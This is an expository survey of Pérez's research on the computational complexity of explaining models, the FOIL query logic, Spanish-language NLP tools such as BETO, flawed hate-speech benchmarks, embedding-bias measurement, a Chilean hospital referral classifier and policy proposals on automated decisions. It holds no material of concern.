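People often say that a decision tree or a simple weighted sum is easier to interpret than a deep neural network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), which Pérez co-wrote with Barceló, Monet and colleagues, made this claim precise enough to prove or refute. Under its definition, one type of model is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question has lower computational complexity for the first type.

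Their opening example is a journal that uses a program to reject papers. An author who asks why might hear that a better introduction and two fewer formulas would have been enough, that any paper over ten pages in small type is rejected, or that the journal accepts only one in twenty papers that do not cite it. These answers correspond to three kinds of question about a model with yes-or-no inputs:

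- **Minimum change:** can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? A sufficient reason is a part of the input that by itself fixes the decision, whatever the rest is.
- **Counting completions:** if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a "yes"?

They also considered the easier task of checking whether a given part of the input is a sufficient reason.

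A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. For example, suppose a perceptron outputs "yes" when 3a + 2b + c is at least 3. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the total is 5, so the output is "yes". Flipping only b gives 3 and flipping only c gives 6, so neither changes the output. Flipping only a lowers the total to 2 and changes the output, so the minimum change is one input.

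The input a = 1 is also a sufficient reason by itself, because the total is at least 3 even if b and c are both 0. The input b = 1 is not, because the total is only 2 when a and c are both 0. The other three completions of b = 1 give "yes".

A quick method answers the first two questions for perceptrons. It ranks the inputs by how strongly their current values support the decision, here a (3), b (2) and c (−1). To find the minimum change, it flips inputs from the top of the list until the answer changes. To find a minimum sufficient reason, it keeps inputs from the top until they determine the answer. This works because each input always pushes the total in the same direction.

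The team compared perceptrons with multilayer networks and with free binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests in which no path tests the same input twice, and a decision tree is a special case. They found:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
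| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. Here the choice is a small set of inputs, and the replies are all the ways of filling in the other inputs.

Every question is at least as hard to answer for multilayer networks as for the other models, which supports the common view that these networks are hard to explain. This is because they can imitate any logical circuit, so questions about them include hard questions about logic. Neither perceptrons nor decision diagrams are easier to explain overall. Even for an ordinary decision tree, finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete. The path that leads to a decision is always a sufficient reason, but it may include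 many tests that did not matter.

Counting is hard for perceptrons because it amounts to counting the selections of items that fit in a bag with a weight limit. It becomes manageable if the perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, and a fast algorithm can approximate the count whatever the weights are. Under standard assumptions, counting for multilayer networks remains hard even with small whole-number weights, and no fast algorithm can approximate the count.

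The table does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard with a few layers. To separate them, the team used parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the problem, here the number of changes allowed, as small. They proved that, for minimum change, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36. This result holds for networks whose weights do not have too many digits, and it depends on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

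All of these are worst-case results. If a problem is NP-complete and P differs from NP, no method is fast on every network and every input. That does not show that a typical trained network, or most of its decisions, would be hard to explain. The hard cases in the proofs are networks built to encode puzzles, and training may rarely produce anything like them. A model with three inputs is easy to check in full, since there are only eight cases. Barceló and colleagues acknowledged that focusing on the worst case was a limitation and suggested looking for features of models that predict how hard they are to explain in practice. They also did not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers tie to human understanding. An algorithm can quickly answer the first two questions about a perceptron with ten thousand weights, but a person may still find the model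 baffling.

Other researchers have adopted the approach. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extended it from single decisions to a model's overall behaviour, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studied models that combine several smaller ones.

### A language for questions about models

The 2020 paper needed a separate analysis for each question. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposed a logic called FOIL, in which users could write their own questions much as they write database queries. Pérez worked on it with Marcelo Arenas, his SPARQL co-author.

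FOIL is first-order logic with two basic statements. Pos(x) means that x is a complete input to which the model answers "yes". The statement x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value and may fill in some of its blanks. With ⊥ for a blank, (1, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 1, 0) is true. Using Full(x) for "x has no blanks", y is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if:

Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

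In words, x is complete, y is part of x, and every way of completing y gets the same answer as x. In the perceptron example, this holds for x = (1, 1, 0) and y = (1, ⊥, ⊥).

FOIL can also express a simple test for bias. For a bank's loan model, a query can check whether two applicants who differ only in protected characteristics, such as age or marital status, would get different decisions. The team noted that this test misses many other forms of unfairness.

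Some short queries are hard to answer even about decision trees. An input is stable if no single change to it reverses the decision. With the perceptron above, (1, 1, 0) is unstable because flipping the value of a reverses the decision, but (1, 1, 1) is stable. Arenas and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a partly filled input to a decision tree has a completion that is stable and gets a "yes".

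They then looked for restrictions that make queries easy. A query can be answered in polynomial time on decision trees if it uses only "there is" or only "for every", but queries limited to "there is" cannot express that an input has no blanks. Adding that condition, along with "every completion gets a yes" and "every completion gets a no", lets the language define sufficient reasons. Queries in this richer language remain easy for perceptrons but become hard for decision trees. Every fixed FOIL query is easy on one restricted kind of decision diagram, which tests all features in the same order on every path and has a limited number of nodes for each feature.

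The team also built a prototype with a more readable syntax, similar to SQL. They ran 60 random queries on 24 decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 inputs. On a personal computer with 2 GB of memory, the queries took 0.213 seconds on average and never more than 2.5 seconds. The tests show that the easy part of the language is practical, but they didn't include any hard queries.

FOIL cannot express counting, so it cannot express SHAP scores, a popular measure of how much each input contributed to a decision. These scores depend on counting completions for many sets of inputs.

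Pérez's co-authors continued this work without him. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), Arenas, Barceló, Miguel Romero and Bernardo Subercaseaux relaxed the definition of a sufficient reason, so that the reason only had to determine the decision with high probability. Finding the smallest such reason was still hard for decision trees. Arenas, Barceló, Subercaseaux and two others returned to FOIL in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2024). They showed that it could not express some important questions and designed new logics for decision trees. Programs can answer queries in these logics with a limited number of calls to a SAT solver, software that searches for values that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers are often fast in practice, though they can be slow in the worst case. The implementation worked on decision trees of the size used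 in industry.

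## Spanish-language tools and public views on artificial intelligence

### Sorting arguments for a new constitution

Alongside his theoretical work, Pérez helped build tools for processing text, mostly in Spanish. The first large project came from a 2016 consultation in which the Chilean government asked citizens what a new constitution should contain. Groups of 10 to 30 people met for half a day, picked seven concepts under each of four headings (values, rights, duties and institutions) and wrote a short argument for each concept. The government had expected at most 3,000 meetings, but more than 8,000 took place, with 106,412 participants.

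Fierro, Pérez and colleagues (2017), in *200K+ Crowdsourced Political Arguments for a New Chilean Constitution*, released the 205,357 arguments with labels. The official form listed 114 concepts, such as "dignity" and "right to education", but groups could also write their own, and did so for 22,015 arguments. Eighteen annotators, mostly with a background in sociology, matched 10,263 of these to concepts on the form, grouped another 8,751 into 47 new concepts, and could not classify the rest. A second team of more than 120 people marked every argument as a policy, a fact or a value judgement, for 15 US cents per argument. About two thirds were policies, such as "The state should provide free education for all". The labelling took months, and the researchers wanted to add arguments from new groups without repeating it, so they tested whether a program could do it.

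Their best program was fastText, a small neural network that averages the lists of numbers that represent the words in a text. It chose the right concept for 71.4% of the arguments written under the form's own concepts, and one version had the right answer among its first five guesses 93% of the time. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, did almost as well, at 71.3%. For concepts that the groups had written themselves, the best program was right 68.7% of the time, compared with an estimated 87% for people.

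Telling policies, facts and values apart seems to have gone better, with 81.1% accuracy against about 85% for people. But a program that always answered "policy" would have scored 73.3%, the share of policies among the arguments in that test. Fierro and colleagues therefore also reported F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases that it finds). The average F1 over the three types, weighted equally, was 65.4 out of 100. Programs like these could suggest a few concepts to a human annotator but could not replace one.

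### BETO

fastText largely ignores word order. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, uses the whole sentence to interpret each word. Google published English and Chinese versions and a multilingual one for more than 100 languages. Pérez and a group of students then trained the first BERT model on Spanish alone, which they called BETO. Felipe Bravo-Marquez and Jocelyn Dunstan wrote in *Aplicaciones de la inteligencia artificial* (2021) that Pérez led this line of work in their research group.

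BETO has 110 million adjustable weights. It was trained on about 3 billion words from Wikipedia, United Nations and government documents, subtitles, talks and news. During training, a program hides some words and the network predicts them, so nobody needs to label the text. Users then train the model a little further on labelled examples of their task.

Cañete and colleagues also collected existing Spanish tests into a benchmark called GLUES. The table compares BETO with the best published results for multilingual BERT when both models were trained on only Spanish examples of each task. BETO had two versions, one of which ignored capital letters, and the table gives the better score for each task.

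| Task | Multilingual BERT | BETO |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| Deciding whether two sentences mean the same | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Sorting news by subject | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Finding an answer in a passage, first training set | 53.9 | 68.0 |
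| Finding an answer in a passage, second training set | 77.6 | 77.6 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest is weak evidence of a better model, because nearly half of the 81,000 examples in the machine-translated training set marked the answer in the wrong place. With the second training set, the two models tied on F1, and multilingual BERT gave exactly the right answer more often (61.8% against 57.1%). Cañete and colleagues also noted that XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model five times as large, scored 85.6 on the first task when its training included examples in other languages.

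It is also unclear how much BETO gained from specialising in Spanish. *Lessons learned from the evaluation of Spanish Language Models* (2022) lists 0.7 billion words of training text for multilingual BERT and 3 billion for BETO, so BETO may have done better partly because it was trained on more Spanish text.

According to the same evaluation, BETO was the only model of its kind for a surprisingly long time, and then others appeared quickly. Some models in *BERTIN* (2022) beat it at finding names and recognising paraphrases. In *Detecting Unassimilated Borrowings in Spanish* (2022), multilingual BERT was slightly better than BETO at spotting foreign words in Spanish text, perhaps because it was also trained on other languages. *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023) still recommended BETO as a simple and stable baseline.

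The BETO model is now of historical interest, since today's large general-purpose models handle Spanish without a separate version. Latin American researchers have moved on to bigger projects. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, report on LATAM-GPT and the collaboration behind the region's first large open language model.

### Hate speech and inflated scores

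By 2018, two research teams had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 for programs that detect hate speech on Twitter, but the platforms were struggling with the problem. To explain this discrepancy, Arango, Pérez and Poblete ran both teams' code on the same English tweets for their 2019 paper, *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. They obtained the same scores but found a mistake in each team's test.

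The first team had trained its word representations on all the labelled tweets, including those it later used for testing. When Arango and colleagues kept the test tweets out of this step, F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

The second team had too few hateful tweets, so it put three copies of each into the data before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same tweet could therefore land in both sets. If 15% of the data goes to the test set, this happens to any given hateful tweet with probability 1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³, or about 38%. A program could then score well by memorizing tweets from the training set. When the copying was done after the split, the F1 score fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

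Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, a further problem that no one had noticed. A program could score well by learning to recognise their writing. When Arango and colleagues divided the data again so that no user appeared in both parts, F1 dropped to 43.9 for one program and 34.9 for the other. On a separate collection of tweets, each program found only about 13% of the hateful messages.

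They tried to repair the data by allowing at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from another source. Trained on this smaller set, the programs reached F1 scores of 53 and 62 for hateful tweets in the separate collection, up from about 21. But they now wrongly flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets, which would make them unusable for moderation. The added source also makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the limit on users.

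Pérez, Javier Carrasco and Aidan Hogan asked whether another benchmark result meant that machines see better than people. On a standard image test, a network made errors on 2.3% of images and a human expert on 5.1%. The three researchers reduced the colours, resolution or visible area of 300 pictures to find the least information with which four networks, and people, could still name the object. People coped better with fewer colours and lower resolution, while the networks needed a smaller patch of the picture, probably because they rely on texture. People recognised 74 to 93% of the pictures reduced to the networks' minimum, but the networks recognised only 3 to 42% of those reduced to the people's minimum. A high score on clear photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a network recognises a face that is far away or half hidden.

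### Measuring bias in word representations

Word embeddings give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so they also pick up stereotypes from the text they are trained on. Pérez, Pablo Badilla and Felipe Bravo-Marquez presented WEFE, their open-source library for measuring this bias, at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2020.

One of the measures in WEFE is WEAT. It compares two groups of target words, X and Y, such as male and female words, with two groups of attribute words, A and B, such as words for career and family. For each target word w, s(w, A, B) is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to those in B. The total is:

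s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

Suppose "brother" has a similarity of 0.6 to "career" and 0.4 to "family", and "sister" has similarities of 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.2 and −0.2, and subtracting the second from the first gives a result of 0.4. A result of zero would mean that the two groups have the same balance of associations.

Other researchers had proposed bias measures that took different inputs and gave results on different scales. WEFE expresses them in terms of target and attribute words, so that users can rank several embeddings by several measures at once. *Fair Embedding Engine* (2020), which introduced a competing library, named two drawbacks: WEFE could not reduce the bias it measured, and it excluded any measure that did not fit this form. In their 2025 software paper, Badilla and colleagues also covered methods for reducing bias.

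A more serious problem with all such measures is that an embedding may score well and still lead to an unfair program. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared bias in embeddings with bias in the programs that use them and found no reliable relationship, so developers who use WEFE have to test the finished program too. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) revisited the question with a modified copy of WEFE that corrected some word lists and a faulty check on the number of training examples.

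### A second check on hospital waiting lists

Chilean law guarantees a maximum waiting time for 85 health problems. Patients with other conditions join a separate, much slower list. A general practitioner writes the reason for a referral in a few words, and someone at the hospital, typically a nurse, decides whether the guarantee applies. The decision can be difficult. For example, cataracts qualify but glaucoma does not, and gallstones qualify in patients aged 35 to 49.

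In *Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile*, Dunstan, Villena, Pérez and a fourth author (2021) built a program to catch mistakes. They took its training examples from a set of 2.1 million past referrals at a health service in Santiago and kept part of the set for testing. The program converts the text into numbers with word embeddings, adds the patient's age and passes both to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

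Embeddings trained on local data worked better than general ones. The team compared embeddings from 56 million words of Chilean referrals with others from 2 billion words of general Spanish. The program ranked a referral that qualifies above one that does not 94% of the time with the Chilean embeddings and 90% of the time with the general ones. BETO did not exist when the hospital began using the program. Even later it would have been a poor fit, because the hospital's servers were too slow for it and it had to split more than 37% of the words in the referrals into pieces.

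Three experts labelled 941 referrals for the final test. When the program classified a patient as qualifying, it was right 92% of the time, but it found only 55% of the patients who qualified. Its overall F1 was 85, against 95 for the experts. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the correct answers came from combining their labels.

At the Sótero del Río hospital, the program rechecked only the referrals that staff had marked as not covered. Over seven months it analysed 4,472 referrals and classified 129 as covered. The employee in charge confirmed 87 of these and corrected them. The program probably missed others, given how many it missed in the test, but a second check with few false alarms can still be worthwhile. It took ten minutes to label 1,000 referrals, which would take a person two hours.

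### Neural networks and the region

In his 2019 article on the Turing Award, Pérez explained the work of the winners, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The opinions he gave were mostly about the history of the field. He wrote that research on neural networks nearly died in the early 1970s because of the networks' mathematical limits and, above all, because researchers had promised human-like systems and not delivered them. He credited the current revolution to the three winners' stubbornness and expected the next one to depend on new stubborn people.

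In the article, Pérez reported the laureates' view that neural networks lacked common sense and could not learn from pictures that a cat cannot fly. They predicted that the next advance would need radically different ideas. LeCun hoped for systems that learn without labelled examples, and Bengio for a combination of networks and symbolic logic. Pérez added that general intelligence requires an understanding of the world beyond any one task, but he did not make clear whether this was his opinion or theirs. Learning from unlabelled text has since become standard, and BETO was an early example in Spanish. However, language models still use the transformer, which already existed in 2019.

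In *Minding the AI Gap in LATAM*, an article the Universidad de Chile dates to November 2020, Pérez and Bárbara Poblete argued that Latin America needs its own data, models and tools because most resources for language processing are in English and creating others takes time and money. Their research group had been developing methods that work in any language and adapting existing techniques to local problems. One of their examples was Twicalli, which detects earthquakes from sudden increases in related messages on Twitter and can help where a dense network of sensors would be too expensive.

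Latin America and the Caribbean are still short of money for AI. Soto and colleagues calculated that the region produces 6.6% of the world's economic output but receives only 1.12% of global AI investment.

In his articles from 2019 to 2021, Pérez writes about the technology of the time and its use in society. He does not discuss whether much more advanced AI could escape human control, so the articles do not show his view on that question.

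### A right to an explanation

Pérez's most detailed public statement on policy is *Sistemas de toma de decisiones automatizadas*, a 2021 article he wrote with the Chilean lawyer Catherine Muñoz and the American computer scientist Jeanna Matthews. It opens with the scandal that led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, and an automated system had treated dual nationality as a sign of high risk. Some families went bankrupt or broke apart.

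According to the three authors, having a human make the final decision does little to reduce such risks, because people tend to trust a program over their own judgement. The hospital program in Santiago is a small counterexample. Dunstan and colleagues reported that the staff were not concerned about explanations because a person made the final decision, and that person rejected 42 of the program's 129 objections. But this was one experienced employee who worked closely with the developers. An official with less time or confidence might behave differently.

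Muñoz and colleagues distinguished obvious discrimination from discrimination that is hard to detect. In obvious cases, a court can compare the system's results for different groups without knowing how it works. In harder cases, a qualified applicant who does not get a job may have only a suspicion, and the system may even have passed a mathematical fairness audit. Systems that learn from past decisions are a particular risk, and Muñoz and colleagues compared using them to treating the past as an oracle of the future we want. If most good nurses in the records fit one profile, for example, a program may reject capable people who do not fit it.

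They also thought transparency was not enough by itself. Wealthier people can sometimes demand information before they accept a system, but governments often impose systems on poor people without asking them. Citizens therefore need to know about the political choices behind the technical ones, such as why a program targets one group or district. The authors wanted public bodies to stop buying AI systems protected by trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. They called for public registers, open tenders, and the publication of contracts and conflicts of interest. Governments could also require open-source code, design documents and test results.

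For individual decisions, the authors proposed the minimum-change question from Pérez's work on the complexity of explanations. A rejected borrower might learn, for example, that a different income alone would have changed the decision. They suggested calling a system interpretable if a program can always answer this question for it in reasonable time. They acknowledged that the definition was narrow. The answer does not identify the cause of a decision, though people may read it that way. They concluded that society, through legislation, should decide what kinds of explanation to require and which characteristics to protect.

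Chile was then preparing to write a new constitution, and the authors wanted it to include a principle of equality aimed at ending the subordination of disadvantaged groups, and a right to transparency and information about automated decisions. Under the equality principle, the law could penalise a system that perpetuated structural injustice even if nobody had intended harm, which would help when the system's workings remained hidden. Ordinary laws would set the details of the right to transparency, and the authors cited the European Union's data protection rules and its AI Act, then still a proposal, as models. They also proposed a duty to assess a system's effects on human rights before using it, which could lead to a decision not to use it. They insisted that the state, not the individual, should be responsible for ensuring that a system is trustworthy.

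The constitutional route failed when voters rejected one draft in 2022 and another in 2023. *Chile's Failed Attempt to Get a New Constitution* (Couso, 2024) connects this outcome with political polarisation. Part of the proposal did enter ordinary law through Law 21.719 on personal data, published in December 2024 and taking effect on 1 December 2026. The law allows people to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, and requires organisations that make such decisions to provide for an explanation, human intervention and a review. This would help the rejected borrower, but the proposal's demands about public purchasing and political choices go well beyond data protection. In May 2024 the government also sent Congress a bill that, like the European act, sorts AI systems by risk.

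Álvaro Soto and Rodrigo Durán of CENIA, by contrast, wrote in their introduction to the 2025 index that Latin America often puts debates about regulation first, and that this may hold back useful technology. Muñoz and colleagues would probably answer that usefulness is not the only test, since they rejected judging these systems by costs and benefits alone.
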